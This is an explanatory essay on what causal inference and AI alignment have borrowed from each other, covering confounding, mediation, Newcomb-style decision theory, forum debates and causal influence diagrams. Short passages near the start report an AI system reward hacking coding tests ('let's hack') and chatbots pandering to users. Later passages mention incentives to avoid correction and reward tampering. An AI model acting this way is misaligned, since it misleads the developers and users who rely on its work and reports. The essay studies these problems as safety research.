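# Causal inference and AI alignment: what each field has taken from the other, and what it has missed

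## What do causal inference and AI alignment each study?

Causal inference is the study of cause and effect. Researchers in the field study what would happen if someone changed a treatment, a policy or a setting, and what data and assumptions they need to find out. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Causal inference developed over the past century in statistics, econometrics, epidemiology and computer science, while alignment is much younger and belongs mostly to machine learning. Despite these different histories, their questions overlap. Alignment researchers ask causal questions when they study whether a training method made a chatbot safer, or which part of a neural network produces a refusal.

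### AI alignment

"Alignment" has several definitions, not all of them compatible. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, gives a common one, which is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intended. But scientists know little about what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if they have any, so in practice most researchers work only on "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

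Developers train an AI system to score well on some measure, but the measure rarely captures everything they meant. A chatbot scored on users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. In another case that Singapore AISI describes, an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking.

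A quality such as helpfulness has no known formula that developers could optimise, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgements instead. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of current alignment and notes that all the leading laboratories use it. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes the usual two-step method. Developers first collect judgements, from people or another AI, about which outputs are better, and fit a reward model that predicts those judgements. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

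The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple way to write down the gap. For a prompt x and an output z, let the learned reward be

r(x, z) = α q(x, z) + (1 − α) s(x, z),

where q is the true acceptability of the output, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how good the proxy is. Training that pushes r upwards can push s upwards too. The paper constructs a small example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive during training. Better data fitting does not remove the problem: according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), high accuracy on familiar preference data does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, and combining several reward models reduces the blind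 spots without eliminating them. Whether a feature wins approval because it makes an answer better, or only because it tends to accompany better answers, is a causal question.

Other researchers work on interpretability. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and these researchers try to work out what the numbers represent and do. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in the activations. Another is to alter the activations and observe how the output changes. Interpretability researchers say that a circuit (a small set of connected components) "computes" a function, or that an attention head (a component that moves information between words) "mediates" a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that these are claims about causal influence within the model,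 whether or not the researchers use causal vocabulary.

### A safety prompt that looks harmful

An example shows what causal inference adds to ordinary data analysis. Suppose a company supplies a chatbot to other businesses, called operators. Operators can switch on a safety prompt, which gives the model extra instructions to be careful. The company has logs of one chat from each of 2,000 users. Half of the users are risky, meaning their requests often lead to harmful chats, and half are ordinary. Operators switch the prompt on mostly for the risky users.

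| Invented data | Prompt on: chats | Prompt on: harmful | Prompt off: chats | Prompt off: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky users | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Ordinary users | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All users | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Within each group of users, harm is rarer with the prompt on. In the bottom row, the prompt appears to nearly double the rate of harm because operators used it where they expected trouble. User type is a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables. A confounder makes the variables correlate even if neither causes the other, or distorts the apparent effect if one does.

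A structural causal model makes this exact. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, such a model consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model, and a probability distribution over those background factors. Write L for user type, A for the prompt (1 for on, 0 for off) and Y for a harmful chat. The model is then

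L = f(U₁), A = g(L, U₂), Y = h(L, A, U₃),

with the U's standing for everything the company did not record. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects gives a causal graph: L → A, L → Y and A → Y.

An intervention, written do(A = 1), replaces the equation for A with the constant 1. Every chat then gets the prompt, whatever the operators' habits, and the arrow from L to A disappears from the graph. The other two equations stay the same, which is a substantive assumption called autonomy. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, warn that it can fail in real systems. If the company forced the prompt on everywhere and users began to share ways around it, the function h would change, and predictions from old logs would be unreliable.

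The same situation can also be described in terms of potential outcomes. Each chat has two: Y(1) is whether it would turn harmful with the prompt on, and Y(0) is whether it would with the prompt off. The company sees only one of them. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually respond by estimating the average difference over many chats, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. That average is the estimand, the quantity the study is designed to estimate.

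Identification is the next step: showing that the available data and stated assumptions fix the estimand's value. Here the assumptions are that a chat's recorded outcome is its potential outcome under the setting it received, that one user's setting does not affect another user's chat, that both settings occur among both types of user, and that within each type the operators' choices are as good as random. Given these, Wang and colleagues show that the average effect equals

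Σ P(L = l) × [E(Y | A = 1, L = l) − E(Y | A = 0, L = l)],

where the sum runs over the user types l. In words: compare like with like, then weight each comparison by that group's share of the whole population. Half the users are risky, so the rate with the prompt on everywhere would be (20% + 2%) / 2 = 11%, and with it off everywhere (30% + 4%) / 2 = 17%. The prompt prevents six harmful chats in every hundred. The raw figures came out the other way because they averaged over different populations, one that was 80% risky and one that was 20% risky.

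This procedure is called adjustment. An analyst could instead weight each chat by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that the operators' habits would give it the setting it got. Both methods depend on the same untestable assumption. If operators also reacted to earlier warnings about particular users, which the logs omit, 11% and 17% would be wrong too, and the analyst could not tell from the table.

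Adjusting for every available variable doesn't help either. Adjusting for a consequence of the prompt, such as how often the model refuses, would remove part of the effect under study. Even adjusting for a variable that precedes the treatment can introduce bias. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes, restricted to mothers without diabetes. A mother's diabetes may depend on her social circumstances, which also affect premature birth, and on her genes, which also affect the child's diabetes. Selecting mothers by whether they have diabetes creates a correlation between these circumstances and genes that was not there before. A causal graph lets a researcher identify such problems before analyzing the data.

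### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns what one observation reveals about another. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For the safety prompt, an association question is how common harm is among chats that had the prompt. An intervention question is how common harm would be if every chat had it, and a counterfactual question is whether a particular harmful chat would have gone well with the prompt on. According to Pearl, answering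 a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate the rule with two models that agree at one level and differ at the next. In the first, one coin determines whether a patient gets a treatment and another determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. All four combinations of treatment and recovery are equally common. The second model uses the same two coins, but patients get the treatment when the coins match. They recover if the first coin lands heads. They also recover if the first lands tails, the second lands heads, and they receive the treatment. The four combinations are again equally common, so no amount of passive observation could distinguish the models. Yet if a doctor treated everyone, half would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second.

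A randomised trial would settle that question, but it would not show what would have happened to a particular patient without the treatment. Suppose that in a third model, half the patients recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it. In a trial, half the patients in each arm would recover, just as they would with the useless treatment in the first model. Yet a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway under the first model, but would have recovered without it under the third.

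Such cases are common. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, proved in the same chapter, states that the levels of a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution collapse into each other with probability zero. Researchers can still draw causal conclusions from observational data, but only with further assumptions, such as the one about operators' choices in the safety-prompt calculation.

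In partial identification, data and assumptions narrow an answer without fixing it. Suppose a perfect trial confirmed the rates for the invented risky users, with 30% of chats harmful without the prompt and 20% with it. The prompt could then have prevented anywhere from one third of the harmful chats to all of them. It would have prevented all of them if it also caused harm in 20 of every 100 chats, each of which would otherwise have gone well. The trial results are consistent with any share in that range, and the answer is exactly one third only if we also assume that the prompt never makes a harmless chat harmful.

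The levels also apply to a network's internals. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. A probe that predicts refusal from activations shows an association. Replacing the activations and observing a change in the refusal rate is an intervention. A counterfactual question asks which change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it actually complied with. Whether any of these findings would carry over to new prompts or another model is a further question, which causal researchers study as transportability.

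### Effects that run through a mediator

Researchers often want to know how a cause produces its effect, as well as how large that effect is. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin. The aspirin may itself affect the disease or change how the drug works. The total effect is what the drug does given patients' actual aspirin habits. A manufacturer hoping to eliminate the headaches needs to know what effect the drug would have if it no longer changed anyone's aspirin intake.

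Let M(0) denote the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug, and M(1) the amount they would take with it. The natural direct effect is the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is the effect of giving the drug while keeping each patient's aspirin at the amount they would take without it. The natural indirect effect is the average of Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is the effect of withholding the drug but changing each patient's aspirin to the amount they would take with it. Pearl also extended the idea to path-specific effects, which are transmitted along any chosen set of arrows in a graph.

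A treatment's direct and indirect effects need not add up to its total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. Suppose too that aspirin alone does nothing. The drug cures this patient, but the direct effect is zero because the drug fails without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin fails without the drug. For this reason, the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) measures the indirect effect with the treatment switched on, as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). This version equals one for this patient, so the two effects add up to the total. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) keeps both versions of the indirect effect and labels them "pure" and "total". A reported indirect effect is therefore ambiguous unless the version is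 specified.

It is also hard to learn from data. Y(1, M(0)) combines an outcome in a world with the drug and an aspirin dose from a world without it, and no patient can be observed in both. Identification requires a cross-world assumption that the aspirin a patient would take without the drug is independent of how that patient would respond to the drug at each aspirin dose, perhaps after adjustment for other variables. Randomising the drug does not test this assumption. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) explains that without it, the data generally give only a range of possible values. With a neural network, unlike a patient, a researcher can observe both conditions by running it twice on the same input.

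### Two traditions in causal inference

Potential outcomes go back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Causal graphs grew out of the geneticist Sewall Wright's path diagrams, and Pearl and the philosopher Peter Spirtes were among those who developed their modern form. Proponents of the two frameworks have argued for decades, but they differ more in language and habit than in logic. A structural causal model yields potential outcomes directly, because Y(1) is whatever the equation for Y returns when A is set to 1. Conversely, *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) proved that every potential-outcome model, even one that breaks the rules structural models obey, is an abstraction of one that a structural model can represent.

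*A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) stresses that the two formalisms are equivalent, but that two particular models of the same situation can still conflict. Gorbach and colleagues cite Markus, who accepts at most a weak equivalence. Their own examples concern convenience. Feedback loops among background variables are awkward to draw as a standard causal graph but cause no trouble in potential-outcome notation, while the diabetes trap is easy to miss without a graph. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, explains why most empirical work in economics stays closer to potential outcomes.

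### Borrowing, independent discovery, misreading and neglect

Similar mathematics alone does not show whether two fields have learned from each other. Better evidence is a citation, a shared author, an acknowledgement, or notation taken over with credit. The history of causal inference has clear examples. Pearl took his subscript notation for potential outcomes from Rubin and credits him in a footnote. In a passage that Bareinboim and colleagues quote, he also traced the link between interventions and graphs to a single slide in a lecture that Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991. Direct contact between causal inference and alignment can be equally clear. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), a tutorial at a conference on uncertainty in AI, presented alignment problems in terms of causal graphs and cited the causal literature.

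In independent discovery, two groups publish the same result, the later one without drawing on the earlier, and ideally someone afterwards establishes who published first. James Robins published the general formula behind the adjustment calculation in 1986. Spirtes and his co-authors, and Pearl, later arrived at it independently and gave it other names. This account comes from Wang and colleagues, who include Robins, so it is not impartial, but anyone can check the publication dates.

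Causal models often assume that the background factors behind different variables are independent of one another. This assumption is severe, but Wang and colleagues report that statisticians new to causal models often regard it as mild. With three yes-or-no variables, a model of all the potential outcomes has 127 free dimensions. Assuming no unmeasured confounding reduces that number to 123, while assuming independent background factors reduces it to 19. However, Wang and colleagues name no statistician who made the mistake. A quoted passage that uses the assumption and gets its meaning or conditions wrong would be stronger evidence of a misreading.

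Neglect is the hardest to establish, because a missing citation shows only that a paper did not mention something. A convincing case needs a paper on a problem that a published tool addresses, evidence that the paper cites none of the literature on that tool, and an argument that the tool would have changed the answer. If the tool would not have changed the answer, leaving it out may have been good judgement.

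## How did the two communities come into contact?

An early point of contact was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was working out a new decision theory on LessWrong, a forum he had started that year. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted by late August, he wrote that readers first needed to study the debate over a puzzle called Newcomb's problem and Judea Pearl's work on causality. From Pearl they needed to learn how a causal graph splits a correlated distribution into functions and independent background factors, how to read independence off the graph, and how to compute a counterfactual by "surgery", meaning the intervention do(X = x). Yudkowsky's longer 2010 paper reviews Pearl's formalism in one chapter and uses it to restate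 the standard answers to Newcomb's problem in another.

Yudkowsky's interest in decision theory came from AI. A system that could rewrite its own code might replace its decision theory, and he wanted a theory that such a system would have reason to keep.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and she has already left.

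Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If you learned that you had taken one box, you would expect to receive 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, but if you learned that you had taken both, you would expect only $11,000.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition influences both the act and the prediction. Setting the act with do() deletes the arrow from predisposition to act, so the opaque box has the same chance of being full either way, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so causal decision theorists usually find the opaque box empty.

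In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition is a confounder, and causal decision theory handles it as an epidemiologist would. That approach is plainly right in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. A causal decision theorist smokes, while an evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because it would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky wanted an agent that would smoke in this problem and still take one box in Newcomb's.

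### Intervening on an algorithm

Yudkowsky's argument starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. If you know the exact initial state of each, the usual rules for causal graphs imply that seeing one display should not change what you expect on the other. Yet if the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will expect the same on Venus. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node, representing the unknown result of the calculation, with arrows to both displays.

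An agent's decision is both a physical act and the result of a calculation, and a good predictor works out the same result in advance. Timeless decision theory therefore intervenes on the result instead of on the physical act. Setting the result to "one box" changes both what the agent does and what the predictor foresaw. The smoking lesion does not compute anyone's decision, so the intervention leaves it unchanged.

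Yudkowsky kept the surgery instead of going back to ordinary conditioning because conditioning goes wrong when agents reason about themselves. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that knows it always picks the best option and has already found one worth 7. When it considers an option worth 6, it reasons that if it chose this option, the option would have to be worth at least 7. The inference is sound, but it contradicts the agent's knowledge that the option is worth 6.

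Yudkowsky objected that Pearl's version treats an action as cut off from the rest of the universe. Someone who has resolved to take both boxes, and who predicts their winnings from the altered graph, will expect the base-rate chance of a million, although people who take both almost never find it. Another MIRI paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), raises a related objection to graphs in which the agent's action is a single node. But Pearl's operator describes a choice imposed from outside, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to use it for a choice the agent makes itself. The base rate is correct when the choice is imposed. If an experimenter forced randomly chosen people to take both boxes after the predictor had left, they would find the million at the base rate.

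Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, follows the same approach. They set out the three theories as rules for maximising expected utility, V:

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Expected V given that act = a | One box | Refrain |
| Causal | Expected V under do(act = a) | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Functional | Expected V under do(output of this decision procedure = a) | One box | Smoke |

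The last row applies Pearl's operator to a new kind of variable, the output of a mathematical function. A doctor can override the habits that determine who gets a drug, so a trial can test whether the rest of the causal graph is right. No such trial is possible for a graph of logical dependence, because nobody can make a function return anything but what it returns. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, that no one has done the same for logical structure, and that it may not be possible within his framework. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In its defence, they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false. That may be so, but someone still has to supply the graph, which in Newcomb's problem is given by the story.

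The theory also differs from standard causal decision theory in how it treats observations. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Causal decision theory takes the observation as given and recommends taking both boxes. Functional decision theory evaluates what the agent's decision procedure should output on seeing two full boxes. Because the predictor decided whether to include the million by predicting that output, the theory recommends leaving the $1,000 behind.

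*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) later brought the idea closer to ordinary causal modelling. It uses graphs in which each variable has an extra node for the rule that determines it, so an agent's decision has a node for its decision rule. Causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention on the decision, which cuts it off from the rule, while functional decision theory treats it as an intervention on the rule.

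The statistician Sjölander (2026) took up the problem in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He complains that decision theorists declare winners without saying what winning means, and quotes a 2020 paper by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein as an example. He measures a theory by the average utility people would get if a policy-maker made everyone follow it, perhaps through education. This makes the decision theory D an ordinary variable that someone could change. Sjölander notes that D resembles the variables in the Levinstein–Soares and MacDermott papers.

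Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing when people switch from evidential to causal decision theory. Assume that everyone's beliefs are accurate and that the predictor is good enough for evidential theorists to take one box. Then causal decision theory does better exactly when

Δ < x/z.

With Yudkowsky and Soares's stakes, x/z is one in a thousand, so even a slight influence of the theory on the prediction favours one-boxing. But a predictor could be very accurate without any such influence. If she relied on age, sex and education, and these correlated with people's decision theories, changing someone's theory would not change her prediction. Δ would then be zero, and followers of causal decision theory would earn $1,000 more than one-boxers. The puzzle as usually stated gives the predictor's accuracy, which does not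 determine Δ. Sjölander compares causal and evidential theory with one of his own and does not analyse functional decision theory by name, but he assumes that theories recommending the same act face the same predictions. On that assumption, followers of functional decision theory, which recommends taking one box, would earn exactly what followers of evidential theory earn.

### Finding causes in observed data

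Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, tried to replace Pearl's graphs. Pearl starts with a list of variables and asks which arrows connect them. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant started with a set of possible worlds and the ways of dividing it up. A factor is one such division, for example by how a coin landed. A set of factors is a factorisation if choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factor, and X comes before Y if Y's history includes all of X's.

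An invented example shows what this adds. A signal X is on 60% of the time, and a receiver's reading Y is wrong in 10% of cases, whether the signal is on or off. An analyst has only the joint frequencies of X and Y, which are correlated, so a causal graph with an arrow in either direction would fit. Garrabrant's method also lets the analyst consider a variable Z, which records whether X and Y disagree. Z is independent of X, because X and Y disagree in 10% of cases whether the signal is on or off. Z is not independent of Y, because X and Y disagree in about 7% of cases when the reading is on and 14% when it is off. Since X and Z are independent, their histories share no factors. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history must belong to the history of Y or of Z. Since none belongs to Z's history, all of them belong to Y's, and X comes before Y.

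The argument assumes that the independence is not a numerical coincidence. If the signal were on exactly half the time, Z would be independent of both variables and the same reasoning would put each before the other. Causality researchers had already used this asymmetry in "additive noise models", in which an effect equals a function of its cause plus independent noise. Jonas Peters and colleagues had extended these models to discrete variables by 2010. Garrabrant's short reference list includes Pearl's *Causality* and a LessWrong post by Yudkowsky, but not that work. His framework is more general, however, because it covers any variable that can be defined on the set of worlds. In 2024 he and several co-authors developed it into factored space models. These are meant for cases where some variables are exact functions of others, which standard causal graphs represent poorly. For example,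 the objects in an image are a function of its pixels.

One LessWrong commenter suggested that many readers there had misread Pearl and come away thinking they could learn about causes from passive data by looking for colliders. A collider is a variable with two causes. If those causes are independent of each other, the data show a pattern that chains and common causes do not produce, which reveals the direction of the causal arrows. The commenter had the impression that this rarely works in practice, that Pearl himself doubts it, and that the misunderstanding came mainly from Yudkowsky. Another participant thought the mistake was mostly one of emphasis.

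Yudkowsky's writings on decision theory give this charge little support. In 2009 he wrote that working out the causal structure of reality is, in general, as hard as building a full AI, and that philosophical puzzles supply that structure in the story. In 2017 he and Soares credited Pearl with a method that uses "observation and experiment", not observation alone. The commenter may still be right about what readers took away, but offered no passage to show it.

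### Ilya Shpitser on the forums

At least one causal inference researcher argued with LessWrong's members directly. Ilya Shpitser, who did his doctorate under Pearl and works at Johns Hopkins University, has posted there as IlyaShpitser. By his own account, he once gave a talk on solving Newcomb-type problems with causal graphs at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. He said the idea was not original, since the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had a similar one in 2012. Yudkowsky and Soares also list Spohn among their forerunners.

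Shpitser later wrote that he did not find any of this "interesting, or relevant for AI safety", and pointed instead to the causal literature on model robustness and algorithmic fairness. In the same comment he advised anyone worried about the end of the world to consider climate change, pandemics and the rise of fascism. Another member, Chris Leong, asked why he had given the talk if he held these views. Shpitser was rejecting the worry behind much alignment research as well as one of its methods, but a reader could follow his advice about robustness without sharing his view of the risk.

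Shpitser had a more technical dispute with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, over a post arguing that an evidential agent who finds a causal structure matching their statistical beliefs will act just like a causal agent with the same structure. Shpitser called the post confused. He pointed out that the graphs A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same statistical relationships, although changing A would affect C only in the first. Christiano replied that the agent's beliefs should include its own decision. If a decision node with an arrow into A is added to both graphs, they no longer imply the same relationships, because the decision correlates with B only in the first.

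Christiano's reply works for those graphs, but it would not work for an agent whose decision shares an unrecorded cause with the outcome, like the chatbot operators who react to warnings missing from the logs. Shpitser also objected that no decision theory in practical use puts the agent inside the graph.

Shpitser also advised a member who hoped to get a grant to work on causal representation learning (getting a model to discover causal variables in raw data). He said that the label covered several unrelated problems and that people in causal machine learning were reinventing the wheel, "often, badly", and he recommended the classical literature. He doubted that data science could predict an AI's unforeseen behaviour, because there is no data on it. The member replied that human preferences are unobserved and might act as confounders, and cited a 2020 paper on imitation learning by Zhang,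 Kumor and Bareinboim.

Shpitser's exchange with Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, was friendlier. Shpitser called a post on agents' incentives "pretty interesting" and supplied two papers about policies that operate along only some causal paths. Judging by a conference paper he linked, this was in 2021. Everitt thought one of the two papers was quite relevant to something his group was doing in a different context, and called this "the benefit of speaking the same language". He asked for a draft of another paper, and Shpitser posted it. The next year, Everitt, Sebastian Farquhar and Ryan Carey published a method for training agents on path-specific objectives. The exchange is evidence that Everitt had seen Shpitser's references by then, but not that the method came from them.

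The forum's members also had complaints. One told Shpitser that they respected his expertise and valued his explanations of causal modelling, but that his last five comments had been politics and "substance-less snark". Another asked why the moderators had not acted. Shpitser wrote that nobody had time for half-baked ramblings on a blog or forum.

### The Causal Incentives Working Group

Everitt had been using Pearl's tools since at least 2015, when he, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter wrote *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Citing Pearl, they applied the do-operator to agents that act repeatedly in an environment with a hidden state. By 2019 he and colleagues were analysing AI safety proposals with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some nodes as an agent's decisions and others as its utility. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*,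 Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain that they used these diagrams because they were concerned that agents might have incentives to avoid correction or manipulate users, and that training can create such incentives in ways that are hard to see.

According to FHI, its researcher Carey and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The group's first four papers covered graphical tests for incentives, agents whose actions users modify, games between several agents, and reward tampering. The reward tampering paper went to *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, and the other three went to AI conferences. The group says its work builds on both literatures, and its website has a reading list for newcomers to each. The causality list starts with Pearl's popular *The Book of Why* and works up to *Causality*, while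 the AI safety list starts with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Members of the Causal Incentives Working Group gave a tutorial at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), where Shpitser's paper had appeared two years earlier. According to the slides (*UAI 2023 tutorial*, 2023), Everitt first introduced causal graphs. Carey then moved from fairness, a topic causality researchers already knew, to the manipulation of people's preferences and human control of AI. By then the group had members at Imperial College London, New York University and the University of Barcelona, among other places.

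### Making the case for causality

Other people urged alignment researchers to pay more attention to causality. A LessWrong post from the time of GPT-3 argued that very powerful AI would plausibly need causal models, and that safety researchers should therefore study how it acquires them. One of its arguments was that causal models need fewer numbers. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million free numbers, but if the variables fall into four separate groups of five, 124 are enough. That saving comes from independence between the groups, which a purely statistical model could exploit just as well. The post's better argument was that a correlation can mislead a system that has to choose what to do.

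On 11 April 2025, Alexis Bellot made a broader case for causality research in *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety*. He wrote that the AI safety community understates the case for this research, and he gave twelve reasons to pursue it. Some are theoretical, such as working out what an AI could ever learn from the data available to it, and others are practical, such as borrowing experimental design from medicine and the social sciences to make safety tests more informative. Bellot thanked Everitt and Jonathan Richens, with whom he published a paper on predicting agents that year, so he was writing from inside this line of research. One commenter connected the post to the older history, remarking that beliefs about functional decision theory and Newcomb-like problems affect how LessWrong discusses causality.

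A few researchers trained in both fields. Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago, works on causal inference and on language models. Zhijing Jin described her route in a 2024 podcast interview with Filan, *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*. She began in natural language processing and learned about alignment from a friend at university. Her doctorate, at the Max Planck Institute in Germany and ETH Zurich, combined language processing with causal inference, and she then took a post at the University of Toronto.

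Filan told Jin that many of his listeners, who already care about alignment, do not see what causal inference has to do with it. Jin answered that researchers can use causal methods to find what produces a model's behaviour, whether in its neurons or in its training. She added that they can also ask whether the model understands the consequences of its own actions, which it needs to do before it can weigh them morally. In one study, her team described sets of correlations to language models in words and asked which causal conclusions followed. The models of the time did only slightly better than chance.

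### The working group's members in 2026

In a profile from late 2025, Everitt (2025) described himself as an AGI safety researcher at Google DeepMind who leads the working group. He and Richens were still publishing with causal influence diagrams in June 2026. They co-wrote *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to train an AI to report honestly on things its developers cannot observe. In the paper's example, developers reward a system for accurate answers about the weather but have no measurement of sunshine. The system could learn to report its beliefs or to give the answers the developers would judge correct. The paper's main theorem is that no training method relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

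Another 2026 paper brought together a causality laboratory and an AI safety organisation. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and Sebastian Weichwald of the Copenhagen Causality Lab wrote *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) with Lewis Hammond, a long-standing member of the working group who is at the Cooperative AI Foundation. They ask when it makes sense to treat several agents as one, and address a puzzle that an earlier paper by members of the group had left open. In a common type of reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) predicts rewards and another (the actor) chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither tries to maximise the actual reward, yet the system as a whole appears to. Jørgensen and colleagues explain this with causal abstraction, a tool from the causal literature for deciding when a simple model faithfully summarises a detailed one.

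Jørgensen and colleagues also changed the group's formalism. In a causal influence diagram, an agent's utility is a node in the graph. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their utilities would be two nodes with a logical connection instead of a causal one, which breaks the assumption that each mechanism in a causal model can vary independently of the others. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore leave utilities out of the graph and define them as functions of its variables. In 2009, Yudkowsky had instead added a node for the result of a calculation so that his graph could represent a logical connection.

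## Can a causal graph show what an AI system has an incentive to do?

The working group's diagrams combine two older tools. The first is the influence diagram, which Ronald Howard and other decision analysts developed to help people make difficult choices. It has one kind of node for the decision, another for what the decision-maker wants, and a third for everything else that matters. The second is Pearl's structural causal models, which supply the rules for interventions and counterfactuals. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) cites Howard and Pearl for these tools, but uses the diagrams to predict what an AI system would do rather than to advise a decision-maker. It assumes that training has produced a system that does as well as possible on its objective.

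In a causal influence diagram, arrows into the decision D show what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows run from causes to effects. As in a structural causal model, each variable has its own function, but D has none until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. An analyst can then work out the effects of interventions in the usual way. The statistician Philip Dawid had proposed a similar hybrid in 2002, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

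Traditional influence diagrams need not be causal throughout, but they must be if they are used to predict incentives. Suppose a chatbot chooses its tone, the user's mood always matches the tone, and the user's rating always matches the mood. An analyst could draw a chain from tone to mood to rating, or separate arrows from tone to mood and from tone to rating. Both diagrams predict the same frequencies of moods and ratings for any tone the chatbot chooses, but the chatbot gains from influencing the user's mood only in the chain. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with pairs of abstract diagrams in an appendix.

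### Four kinds of incentive

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues for the working group, gives the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and must decide whether to turn on his sprinkler. He has read the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper arrived. The weather affects the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and the newspaper affects only what Mr Jones knows.

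| Incentive | Meaning | Graph test | Variables that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better by observing X before deciding | Draw an arrow from X to the decision. X must then carry information about a utility the decision affects, beyond what the decision and the other observations carry | Forecast, weather |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to changes in X | A directed path from X to the decision, once useless observations are gone | Forecast, weather |
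| Value of control | The agent could do better by controlling X | A directed path from X to utility, once useless observations are gone | Forecast, weather, grass |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision affects its utility by way of X | A directed path from the decision through X to utility | Grass |

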